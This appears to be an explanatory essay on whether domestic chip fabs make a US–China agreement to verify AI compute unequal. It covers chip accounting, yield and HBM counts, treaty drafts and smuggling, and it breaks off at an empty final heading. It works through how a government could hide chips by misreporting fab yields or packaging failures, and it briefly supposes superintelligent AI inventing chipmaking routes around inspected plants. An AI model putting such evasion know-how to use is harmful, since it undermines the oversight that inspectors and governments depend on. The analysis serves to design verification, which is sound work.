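# Domestic chip factories and the balance of a US–China agreement to verify AI computing power

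## What verification of AI computing power has to prove

States that agreed to limit AI development would verify each other's AI computing power by checking how many AI chips each has, where the chips are and what they run. AI chips are processors for large-scale AI work, and AI companies use them by the thousand in data centers. Researchers call the computing power these chips provide *compute* and measure it in operations or in numbers of chips. The United States and China have no agreement to verify AI computing power, but researchers have drafted several and worked out in some detail what the two governments would need to check.

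Suppose the US and China agree to stop training AI models above a certain size. Each can monitor the other's known data centers, with inspectors on site if the treaty allows them, but this achieves little if the other keeps several thousand more chips in an unreported building. Each government therefore needs information about chips it has never seen. If a country buys all its chips abroad, the sellers' records are a place to start. A country that makes its own chips also keeps its own production records, and the dispute is over whether that difference makes any US–China agreement lopsided.

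The number of hidden chips that would matter depends on the agreement's terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, and coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any concentration of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and researchers measure other chips in "H100-equivalents". At 40 percent of the peak rate, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 operations in about a month, while sixteen would need about five years.

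Other drafts set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found limits as high as 10^27 operations, which by the same arithmetic would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than nine months. A hidden stock of a thousand chips would defeat the strict agreement but have little effect on one with a limit that high.

### Why an agreement would count chips

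A treaty could in principle limit any of the things AI development needs, including data, algorithms, electricity and computing power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons to choose computing power. Frontier AI cannot do without it, large amounts of it are physically conspicuous, governments can deny it to others (whereas anyone can copy an algorithm), it lends itself to measurement, and few companies make or own it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues against the alternatives because electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space to find.

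Four of the UN brief's reasons would hold wherever the chips came from. Another reason, the small number of companies, depends on who has factories, so it weakens with each new country that makes chips.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into parts. Say a company reports that it spent the spring training a weather model on 20,000 chips. Inspectors have to establish that the chips did this, that the model breaks no rule, and that the same chips did no unreported work. These checks all concern chips whose location the inspectors already know. Inspectors must also establish that the country has no other large group of chips anywhere. *Undeclared compute* means chips that a party to an agreement has but does not report.

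A government that wanted to cheat would choose the easiest route, so Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part. If inspectors would catch a false report nine times in ten but find a hidden cluster only three times in ten, the government would hide a cluster, and the chance of catching it would be about three in ten, however good the checks on declared chips were. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the same point about software that would check whether AI models are being run for forbidden research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so the screening gives high confidence only if it covers virtually every relevant cluster.

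*Certifying absence* means concluding, with a stated confidence, that a state has no undeclared compute above a stated amount. Both numbers are negotiable. Verification cannot provide certainty, but Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent as a level of confidence that a government might find sufficient. Absence is hard to establish because a single hidden data center would disprove it, and checking declared data centers cannot rule out a hidden one.

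Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can identify most data centers of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owners don't disguise them. If an owner does, nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000. The strict draft is concerned with sites as small as about a thousand chips, so satellite searches cannot verify compliance with it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward. Inspectors would have to account for nearly all AI chips and show that those chips are being used for something permitted. Comparing the number of chips made or imported with the number declared is called *chip accounting*, and it shifts the verification problem from data centers to chip production.

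### The making of an AI chip

Chip production begins with design. Nvidia and AMD design their own AI chips, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, also lists Google (with Broadcom) and Amazon (with partners such as Marvell and Alchip) as designers. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) describes those two firms gaining ground there as Nvidia retreats. Designers everywhere depend on specialized software, and most of its suppliers, such as Cadence and Synopsys, are American, according to Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain*.

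A *fab*, or chip factory, prints a chip's design in layers onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Older printing machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which draws finer circuits. The Dutch company ASML makes all the world's EUV machines. The fabs that use them are nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced fabrication. Its Chinese counterpart, SMIC, is behind the leading edge, according to MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy.

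Workers cut the finished wafer into chips, called dies, and some of the dies fail. The share that work is the *yield*. Companies guard this number, but anyone converting a count of wafers into a count of working chips has to know it or guess it.

The die that does the calculating needs memory that can keep up with it, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all HBM. In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, had begun producing small quantities of an advanced type, HBM3E. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), relaying Reuters, put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent, against around 70 percent at SK Hynix. An outsider who knew exactly how much CXMT had started to make,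 but knew the yield only to within that range, could still be wrong about the working output by half.

Packaging joins the calculating die to the memory stacks. Leading AI chips use TSMC's CoWoS method, which places the die and stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging, which firms such as ASE in Taiwan, Amkor in the United States and JCET in China carry out, cannot make the connections dense enough. Finally, manufacturers mount the packaged chips in data center servers. Many electronics companies can do this assembly, so control over it is much looser than over the earlier steps.

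According to Epoch AI, a fab makes the die that does a chip's calculations roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packaging follows about 8 weeks before shipment. An inspector who counted only finished chips on the day a treaty took effect would therefore miss about four months of output already in production.

Some steps in chip production reveal more than others about how many AI chips a country has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that HBM and advanced packaging are used almost exclusively for AI, while the most advanced wafers also go into phones and personal computers. In 2025 the four big American designers took over 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity but only about 12 percent of its advanced dies. How much HBM a country can get is therefore a much better guide to how many AI chips it has than whether it has an advanced fab.

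### Importers, producers and the states between them

An *import-dependent state* must buy all its AI chips from abroad. A foreign company therefore has its own record of each chip's original sale, and has no duty to help the buyer hide it. Smuggling and resale can obscure that record, but the buyer doesn't control it. A *fab-owning state* has factories on its territory that can make AI chips, whoever owns them. The United States is one because TSMC has a plant in Arizona. The first record of a chip made in such a plant is within reach of the government under inspection.

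These are the ends of a scale, and countries fall somewhere along it. A state may make its own calculating dies but import its HBM, or make both but rely on foreign machines. CXMT is an example of this reliance. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) describes a Chinese industry trying to expand while it faces restrictions on imports of critical equipment. Even the leaders are not self-sufficient, since SK Hynix and the fabs that make the most advanced dies need ASML's machines to add production lines. A country at the far end of the scale would make its own dies, memory, packaging and lithography machines, and no country does all of this at the leading edge today.

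Each foreign input leaves a record with a foreign seller. If a state imports all its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the number of stacks it has bought limits the number of AI chips it can have built. That limit weakens as the state replaces imports with domestic production, and it can weaken before domestic production is large. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in November 2026 that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, but that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. The memory could have come from old stock, undisclosed purchases or a domestic supplier, and an outside verifier would need to know which.

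### What "asymmetric" can mean

People who call a US–China agreement asymmetric may have quite different complaints in mind.

They may mean that the two sides have unequal confidence in the findings. To use invented figures, after a year of inspections Washington might be 70 percent sure that China had no more than 10,000 undeclared chips, while Beijing was 95 percent sure of the same about the United States. A domestic fab matters most obviously in this sense, because it removes a record that the other side could have checked.

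They may instead mean unequal intrusion. The two governments could insist on equal confidence and find that it requires resident inspectors in one country's fabs but only a review of sales records for the other. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often stand in for technology that does not exist yet, so a government can often gain confidence through more intrusive inspections, which the host has to accept. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe this as the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance also seems to make a state less safe. They consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. How much a simple chip count would expose is debatable. Baker and colleagues regard declarations of who owns chips as much less sensitive than declarations of what the chips do. The UN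 brief expresses more concern, and describes the tradeoff as sharpest where basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal other secrets. Inspectors inside a fab would also see its yields and working methods.

The third complaint is that cheating could harm one side more than the other. Baker and colleagues warn that one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage, but that disadvantage need not be equal for both. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would cede the American lead in AI. A secret Chinese project would then deprive the United States of a lead it had given up voluntarily, while a secret American one would deprive China of its chance to catch up. The harm would also depend heavily on how quickly the other side could recover. A government that could restart large training runs within weeks of discovering a violation has less to fear from 20,000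 hidden chips than one that would first have to find a supplier.

An agreement can be equal in one of these respects and very unequal in another, so evidence about one does not settle the others. For example, even if fabs lower confidence, the country with less confidence would not necessarily suffer more from cheating.

It also matters whether an imbalance is *inherent*, meaning that it would persist under any design of agreement, or only true at present. China's difficulty with HBM is only true at present, since a better production line would end it. The concentration of the world's supply in a few companies could also change, although Koopmanschap and Barten think this unlikely in the coming years. A government's authority on its own soil may be an inherent difference. It can refuse inspectors entry to a domestic fab or order the manager to falsify the books, but it cannot order a foreign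 seller to do the same. A treaty could require the government to let inspectors in, and the main dispute is whether that would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address this question, since they leave aside how each country would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

There are three positions on this question. The first is that the difference is inherent, because outsiders can count the chips a country imports but must rely on a state with its own fabs for the record of what it makes. The second is that the difference exists only at present, because fabs are few, large and hard to move, and inspectors with enough access could count their output in any country. The third is that the two sides will know different amounts about each other, but that this does not decide the bargain, since each would have reason to fear the other's hidden chips and therefore to accept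 checks on its own.

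## The case that domestic fabs make verification unequal

The argument that domestic fabs make verification inherently unequal is about counting chips. To certify that a country has no undeclared chips, inspectors need to know how many it could have obtained. Foreign sellers can tell them how many it imported, but for chips made domestically, inspectors depend on a manufacturer that has to obey the government under inspection. They should therefore be less sure about a country with its own fabs than about one without.

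Each step of this argument has support in the verification literature, but the papers that support the steps do not draw its conclusion. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) comes closest. An appendix describes how a treaty body could establish that a country had no large undeclared group of chips, by showing that any attempt to make chips secretly or remove them from a declared site would have come to light. A government could make chips secretly by declaring its machines honestly but under-reporting what they produce, by adding undeclared machines to a declared fab, or by building a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab could not produce frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex. That leaves the first two methods, which a country without fabs cannot use.

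Baker also proposes ways of detecting each kind of cheating, so the appendix supports the argument's premises more than its conclusion. Scher and colleagues also think it feasible to monitor chip production, with the caveat that China has an "emerging domestic supply chain." They worry that a country could join the agreement, build up chip production and then leave, since its fabs could keep producing for years. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any fab that inspectors could not track. All of them treat an unmonitored fab as a serious danger, but they expect monitoring to deal with it. Anyone who thinks domestic fabs make verification inherently unequal has to show that one side would still know less than the other even if the fabs were monitored.

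### The accounting equation

Chip accounting comes down to one sum:

hidden stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − declared stock

The opening stock is every chip, declared or not, that the country had when the count began. Production and imports are the chips it has since made or brought in, including smuggled ones. Exports are chips that have left the country, and retirements are chips that their owners have scrapped. For example, a hypothetical country that started with 500,000 chips, made 200,000, imported 100,000, exported 20,000 and scrapped 30,000 would now have 750,000. If it declared 700,000, it would be hiding 50,000.

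An error in any term carries over in full to the result. A government that wanted to hide chips would understate what it had gained or exaggerate what it had lost, for example by reporting that it had melted down chips it had kept. Outsiders can check some of these figures much better than others.

| Term | Import-dependent state | Fab-owning state |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Sellers' past records, which miss smuggled chips | The same records, plus past domestic output that only the producer recorded |
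| Production | Zero, unless the state has a secret fab | The producer's own records, or an outside estimate from wafers and yield |
| Imports | Sellers' records, which miss smuggled chips | The same |
| Exports | Foreign buyers' records | The same |
| Retirements | Inspectors have to watch the destruction | The same |
| Declared stock | Inspectors can count it on site | The same |

The two kinds of state differ only in current production and in the part of the opening stock that came from past production.

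Nobody can accurately count the opening stock today for either kind of state. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on Epoch AI's data, report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remainder, 1.12 million are in the Chinese total and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The researchers had identified the data centers that house only 15 percent of the chips. But an error in the opening stock doesn't grow. If inspectors miss 50,000 chips on the first day, they will be missing the same 50,000 five years later, when newer chips will have made those less valuable. If inspectors undercount production, they can miss more chips every month, and those will be the newest the country can make.

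Legal imports are easier to count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes American rules that require Nvidia's H200 chips, made in Taiwan, to pass through a US testing laboratory before reaching China, so that Washington can collect a 25 percent tariff. This also lets the US government record each shipment. By one estimate the institute cites, the rules would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese fabs were likely to make in 2026. If they bought that many, most of China's new high-end chips that year would have a foreign record. The institute warns that American leverage is limited once the chips are in China, but this limit matters more for checking how the chips are used than for counting how many were imported.

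### What a false yield figure could hide

A hypothetical fab processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 80 dies. These figures are invented, but the volume is plausible, since SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. In this example, inspectors know the exact number of wafers, perhaps because they have tracked the fab's purchases of blank ones, but the government reports a yield of 35 percent when the real yield is 45 percent.

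| Each month | Reported | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Possible dies | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Yield | 35% | 45% |
| Working dies | 280,000 | 360,000 |

The fab makes 80,000 more working dies a month than the government admits, or 960,000 a year. If each finished AI chip contains two dies, that is enough for 480,000 chips.

At this volume, each percentage point of yield amounts to 48,000 finished chips a year. Inspectors would have to know the year's average yield to within about two points to rule out 100,000 hidden chips, and to within about 0.02 of a point to rule out 1,000, the scale at issue in the strict draft by Scher and colleagues. No outside estimate is nearly that precise. The problem can arise even if no one lies, because yields usually rise as a production line matures. An honest figure from January may be several points too low by June.

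The hidden dies would be useless without memory. If each finished chip took eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (another assumed figure), the government would need 3.84 million stacks that no foreign seller had recorded. A state that imports its memory would struggle to get them. The fab argument therefore fully applies only to a state that makes its own calculating dies and either makes its own memory or has a large stockpile of it. Inspectors inside the fab might also detect the false yield figure by counting rejects, since a 35 percent yield implies 520,000 failed dies a month and this fab has only 440,000.

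Technology built into the chips might in principle make up for poor production records. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would not run work that broke the agreement, which would make a hidden cluster useless for cheating. But inspectors would first have to find the fabs and confirm that their chips had this feature. Baker and colleagues list untrusted designers and manufacturers among the severe problems with such features, especially between the United States and China. A government able to falsify a fab's yield could also order its engineers to build in a way around the lock. Extensive disclosure of chip designs, with checks of the finished hardware against them, might solve this, but it would require far more openness than counting chips. Beijing also has little reason to trust a security feature designed by Nvidia.

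### Whether importers can be certified

The argument also assumes that inspectors can use foreign sellers' records to work out how many chips an importer has. Smuggling puts this in doubt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total compute, and at the top of the range smuggled chips would make up most of it. Cases in indictments and press investigations add up to nearly 300,000, though prosecutors have not yet proved most of these allegations in court and some of the chips may never have reached China.

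Even if China had never made an AI chip, Washington would have this same uncertainty of more than a million H100-equivalents about how many China had. That range is too wide for even the most permissive limits researchers have proposed. Sellers' records accurately identify the first buyer, but the chips may have changed hands since.

In one case that Epoch AI includes, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since its founding in 2023. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 could be detected because a foreign seller knew how many processors it had shipped. The two counts could not show where the missing processors had gone, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone to China.

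The Megaspeed gap suggests a reply in defense of the fab argument. A smuggled chip is still part of its manufacturer's reported output, so if inspectors added up the chips declared by every country and compared the total with that output, the total would fall short. In principle, they could detect large-scale smuggling this way even if they couldn't tell which country had the chips. But the comparison would not reveal a chip that a domestic fab never reported, because that chip would be missing from both figures.

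In practice, the world total is far too imprecise for this. Epoch AI's central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 smuggled chips, about a seventh as many as the 3.36 million that Koopmanschap and Barten assign to smaller companies and unknown owners. Scher and Thiergart accept that their plan for inspectors to locate and count chips depends on preventing smuggling. A treaty might make that easier. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China today, and a Chinese government that joined an agreement could choose to declare them.

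Importers' chip holdings cannot be certified at present, and the fab argument is wrong if it means that they can. It still holds as a claim about who can improve the records. The United States, Taiwan and the companies that sell chips can tighten their control over sales without the consent of the buyer's government. They could require resellers to prove where chips went, or stop supplying a company like Megaspeed until it explained the discrepancy. Nobody outside China can do the same for a Chinese fab without Beijing's consent. Smuggling makes importers and countries with their own fabs look more alike today than they would under a well-run agreement.

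China both imports and produces chips, so uncertainty about each adds to the uncertainty about its total computing power. The estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had such a wide range that the article urged Washington to make cloud companies identify their customers. A better count of Chinese fabs would remove only part of that uncertainty.

### From lower confidence to an unequal agreement

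Even if producers are harder to verify than importers, a US–China agreement would not necessarily be unequal, because both countries have fabs. TSMC's Arizona plant could under-report its yield just as a Chinese fab could. The argument holds only if a larger share of China's chip supply than of America's is recorded only domestically. This is plausible, since American companies still get most of their advanced dies from Taiwan while Chinese companies increasingly buy Chinese chips. But Taiwanese records make the United States easier to verify only if Beijing can see them and believes them.

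Lower confidence can still be enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that technical evidence can reduce doubt but that governments decide how much doubt to tolerate. Washington might accept being the less certain side if it thought the alternative was worse. Daley also warns that opponents of an agreement can present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. The yield example could be used this way. It supposes that a government misreports yield by ten percentage points every month for a year, finds memory for the extra dies, and packages and installs 480,000 chips without being exposed by any inspector, satellite or defector. Each step is possible, but a government planning to cheat would have to consider the chance of failing at any of them.

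### The argument that China would not comply

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject an agreement on political grounds. In their view, the United States would obey a treaty because it is bound by the rule of law at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China obeyed it. They add that China would gain from slowing everyone down because it is behind in AI models and hardware. They put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They conclude that Washington should, instead of negotiating, deny China the inputs to AI, including chips, cloud access, chip-making tools, designs and skilled people, and press its allies to do the same.

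Dodge and Hochberg expect cheating because the Party could order forbidden work on chips it had declared. That objection doesn't depend on where China gets its chips. It would still apply if China had no fabs and bought every chip from Taiwan, with a perfect record of each sale. It would not apply to a treaty between two countries with independent courts and large fabs, though each would still have trouble checking the other's yields. Better access to fabs would make yields easier to check but would not address the objection.

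Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat, citing its conduct under trade agreements, German violations of the Versailles Treaty, and Soviet violations of arms-control treaties. Baker, who reviewed the nuclear treaties in detail, judged Soviet and Russian compliance considerably better than they do. A government that intends to cheat may still get caught, but Dodge and Hochberg argue that verification is close to impossible because someone can use the same AI model for legal work in the morning and for a phishing campaign at noon without any visible change in inventory. This is a difficulty for rules about how people use models, but not for a count of chips, because a government that builds a secret cluster does change its inventory.

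Denying inputs also requires knowing where chips go. Dodge and Hochberg concede that enforcement is leaky, and mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that the leaks have supplied a large part of China's compute. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of the key inputs will last between five and ten years, and they think ten years is achievable only with proper controls. Chinese fabs matter to their argument mainly because they weaken the remedy, since Washington cannot withhold chips that China makes for itself.

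## The case that chip production can be monitored in any country

The opposing position is that outsiders have no record of Chinese chip production because they have not been let into the fabs. SMIC's plants turn wafers into dies just as TSMC's do, and inspectors inside could count both the wafers and the dies. A treaty could give them that access, and chips made in Shanghai would then be no harder to account for than chips bought from Taiwan.

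Much of the factual support comes from Scher and Thiergart, who report that fewer than 20 facilities make the world's cutting-edge AI chips. They think tracking these plants and their scarcest equipment, such as EUV machines, could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than rely mainly on searching for secret data centers. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and a government could hide it among hundreds of larger data centers. If developers learn to train one model across many sites, twenty such clusters could do the work of a single site with 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart allow that a search might succeed if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but they consider tracking chips more reliable even then. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),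 which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, gave the same advice in its 2026 *Summary* of the paper.

### From the wafer to the data center

The proposals describe different parts of a monitoring system. Put together, they would work roughly as follows.

Each government would start by declaring the chips it already has. Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, governments would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, listing its location, the number and type of its chips, and any available serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days.

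The governments would also list their fabs. China's list would have to include more than SMIC's. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, named three other Chinese fabs that had legally bought advanced chipmaking tools, including a Huawei plant in Dongguan. Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as one fab. SemiAnalysis described two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. American export rules treated the buildings as separate plants and restricted only one, although they operated as a single factory. Inspectors who monitored only one building would miss any wafers that left through the other.

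A list of lithography machines would show how much each fab could produce, but it would have to include older DUV machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, explains that SMIC makes advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times in a DUV machine, a technique called multi-patterning. An inventory of EUV machines alone would miss this production. Repeated exposures also reduce the number of wafers a machine can process in a given time, so inspectors would need to know how many exposures each chip requires to calculate a fab's capacity.

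Inside the fab, inspectors would count the blank wafers going in and the working dies and rejects coming out. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors also use cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews, and check that the plant's capacity matches what its owner claims. Everything leaving the site would go through a monitored gate, as arms inspectors have done at missile factories. Other inspectors would count memory stacks leaving the memory plants and finished chips leaving the packaging plants.

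From there, each chip would be tracked by its serial number to a data center. Under the treaty draft, governments would give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and inspectors could watch the move. At the data center, inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with the register, and cameras would show whether anyone removed chips between visits.

The most important number in this system is the count of finished chips leaving the packaging plant. Inspectors need the earlier counts, including the fab's yield, mainly to detect dies sent to an undeclared packaging line.

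### Memory as a second count

The hypothetical fab hid 80,000 working dies a month by reporting a 35 percent yield when the real figure was 45 percent. An independent count of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could expose them. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* notes that manufacturers add HBM only at packaging, so inspectors can count it without relying on the fab.

The 280,000 dies that the government reports would make 140,000 finished chips a month, which need 1.12 million memory stacks at eight per chip. The real output of 360,000 dies makes 180,000 chips, which need 1.44 million stacks. If inspectors at customs and at the memory plants record 1.44 million stacks, but only 1.12 million arrive at the declared packaging plants, they know that 320,000 stacks a month are going somewhere else, even if they still believe the false yield.

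The government could not explain this gap by saying that packaging had ruined the missing stacks, because a ruined package also uses up dies, and the government has declared only enough dies for 140,000 packages. It would do better to report the fab's yield honestly, send all the parts to a declared packaging plant and lie about how many packages fail there. If all 180,000 packages worked, it could claim that 40,000 had failed and keep those. The counts of dies and memory would then agree. The claimed survival rate of 78 percent would be believable, since industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips survived packaging, according to Wccftech.

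A memory count therefore shows how many chips a country began to assemble, but only inspectors at the packaging plant can tell how many it finished. The treaty draft addresses this by counting a defective chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. The government in this example would therefore have to produce 40,000 chips every month that inspectors would accept as broken.

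Memory is an independent check only if someone outside the government's control counts the stacks, such as a foreign seller. If the stacks come from a Chinese plant, the same government could falsify both figures. At the yields Popa gave for CXMT, a large plant could hide all 320,000 stacks by reporting a yield of 23 percent instead of 30, and an outsider would have no reason to doubt it. Inspectors would therefore need to be in the memory plant as well. Even so, to cheat, the government would now have to falsify records consistently at two kinds of factory and run a secret packaging line, and staff at any of these sites might talk.

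The count would also have to be very accurate. An error of 1 percent in 1.44 million stacks a month amounts to 21,600 finished chips a year, which might not matter under a permissive limit but is far too many for the strict draft. Inspectors can at least count stacks one by one, because they are separate objects, whereas anyone outside the fab can only estimate its yield.

Analysts already do a version of this calculation from public information. The model behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* uses estimated chip production to calculate how many wafers and how much memory and packaging those chips required, then compares the result with the industry's capacity. Inspectors could instead work from parts to chips, using counts in place of Epoch AI's assumed yields. The model covers the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so an equivalent for Huawei would need data that Chinese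 companies do not publish.

### What the treaty draft says about production

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would make most of this system mandatory. A technical body set up by the coalition would coordinate the monitoring of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) plants, fabs, testing, packaging and assembly, and would track each new AI chip until someone installed it in a declared facility. The monitors could distinguish AI chips from phone chips made in the same plants, and ignore the phone chips, because AI chips have far more HBM and large blocks of circuitry for multiplying matrices. Because the HBM is added during packaging, inspectors inside the fab would have to recognize AI chips by the design of the die.

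The draft treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips because chips are useful for only a few years. Members could normally sell chips to one another, and the technical body would track each sale. A sale of equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which would weigh the risk that the buyer would divert the machines or leave the agreement. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor equipment.

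The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so each could veto the other's purchases. China could block a new ASML machine for Arizona, and the United States could block one for SMIC. Although the same rule would apply to both, using the vetoes would affect them unequally, because TSMC would keep its EUV machines while SMIC would be left with DUV. The council could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips, so that no member built up enough spare capacity to quickly overtake the others after withdrawing.

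If inspectors could not track production at a particular plant, that plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Scher and colleagues also describe a more drastic fallback, banning the production of all new AI chips if monitoring fails generally. The world would lose whatever useful work those chips would have done, and inspectors would still have to confirm that the plants had closed or were making something else. A full closure is much easier to verify than the number of chips a plant makes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring, which don't require anyone to enter the building. However, a plant that switched from AI chips to phone chips would look much the same in satellite images.

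### Methods that work whoever made the chip

Hidden chips can also be found without monitoring production. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be enough to confirm compliance by itself once fully developed. If most of them worked equally well on Chinese and Taiwanese chips, a domestic fab would matter less. The table sorts the layers by whether they depend on the chip's manufacturer and whether they could reveal an undeclared site.

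| Layer | Depends on who made the chip? | Reaches undeclared sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Yes, inspectors have to trust the designer and the fab | Only if the hidden chips have the features |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Much less, since some versions fit existing chips | No, someone has to install them |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Much less, since they also fit existing chips | No, someone has to install them |
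| Whistleblower programs | No | Yes, if someone who knows comes forward |
| Interviews with staff | No | Yes, if someone lets the secret slip |
| National intelligence | No | Yes, possibly without the other side's consent |

Baker and colleagues define a layer as including some method for finding hidden clusters, so they would not agree that the two layers that use external devices are no help in finding them. Those layers could help by showing that declared chips have stayed where they should be, but the devices themselves cannot detect a chip that was never declared.

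The three layers that rely on people and spies are best at reaching undeclared sites, and none of them depends on who made the chips. An engineer who installed 20,000 chips in a disused factory knows about them whether they came from Nvidia or Huawei. Governments could also use these three layers soonest, since Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart add that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. A government staffing a secret fab would have to draw on a small group whose movements others could follow.

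This is good evidence for the access position, but it can't certify that a country has no hidden chips. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three layers as unclear, because their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A whistleblower can prove that a hidden cluster exists, but inspectors can't conclude from a year without whistleblowers that a country has fewer than 10,000 hidden chips. They would still need to count production to estimate how many chips might be missing.

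### Whether the case fits China

Most claims that production monitoring is feasible are about the supply chain outside China. Koopmanschap and Barten base theirs on the dominance of TSMC, ASML and the three main HBM suppliers, none of which is Chinese. Scher and Thiergart cite a paper on governing computing power and TSMC's own list of its fabs for their figure of fewer than 20 facilities. Scher and colleagues note that probably only two or three TSMC plants use the process that makes most AI chips. Inspectors could track most of the world's AI chips by monitoring those plants, but they would miss chips made by the Chinese company SMIC.

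These findings are also connected. Koopmanschap and Barten take the rule that untracked fabs must stop from the MIRI draft, and treat the resulting system as technically sufficient. So far the case rests on a small group of researchers who cite one another and much the same facts about TSMC.

Scher and colleagues briefly address the objection. After their caveat about China's emerging supply chain, they conclude that monitoring existing production still seems quite feasible, but they do not explain how it would work in China. Very similar notes on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* omit the caveat.

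Inspectors need chip production to be concentrated in a few buildings, but it matters little which country they are in. Chinese production is concentrated too, in SMIC and a few other companies. A chip factory is also much harder to hide than a data center, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain true even if smaller factories become practical. If China has ten relevant factories, ten teams of inspectors could cover them. TSMC's dominance does matter for enforcement, because Taiwan could stop production at a TSMC factory that refused inspection, while only Beijing could do so at an SMIC factory.

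Scher and Thiergart's prediction that governments could prevent covert production for years is harder to defend, because it relies partly on tracking EUV machines. AEI estimates that SMIC's DUV method makes its most advanced chips 40 to 50 percent more expensive than TSMC's equivalents, with yields as low as 20 percent. SMIC and Huawei have accepted those costs and yields, and a government building a secret fab might accept much worse. Scher and Thiergart warn against assuming that states could do only what companies find economical, and they imagine a cheating state spending billions of dollars. Their prediction would be more reliable if inspectors also tracked DUV machines, but this would be much more work because those machines are cheaper and more widespread. ASML's sales records also would not include machines that China had built itself.

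Scher and Thiergart think superintelligent AI might invent ways of making chips that bypass the plants under inspection, which could also weaken the forecast. In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) thinks a new chipmaking method is unlikely in the near term because new processes have historically taken decades to mature. That history is a weaker guide if AI systems do much of the research.

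### Chips made before the inspectors arrived

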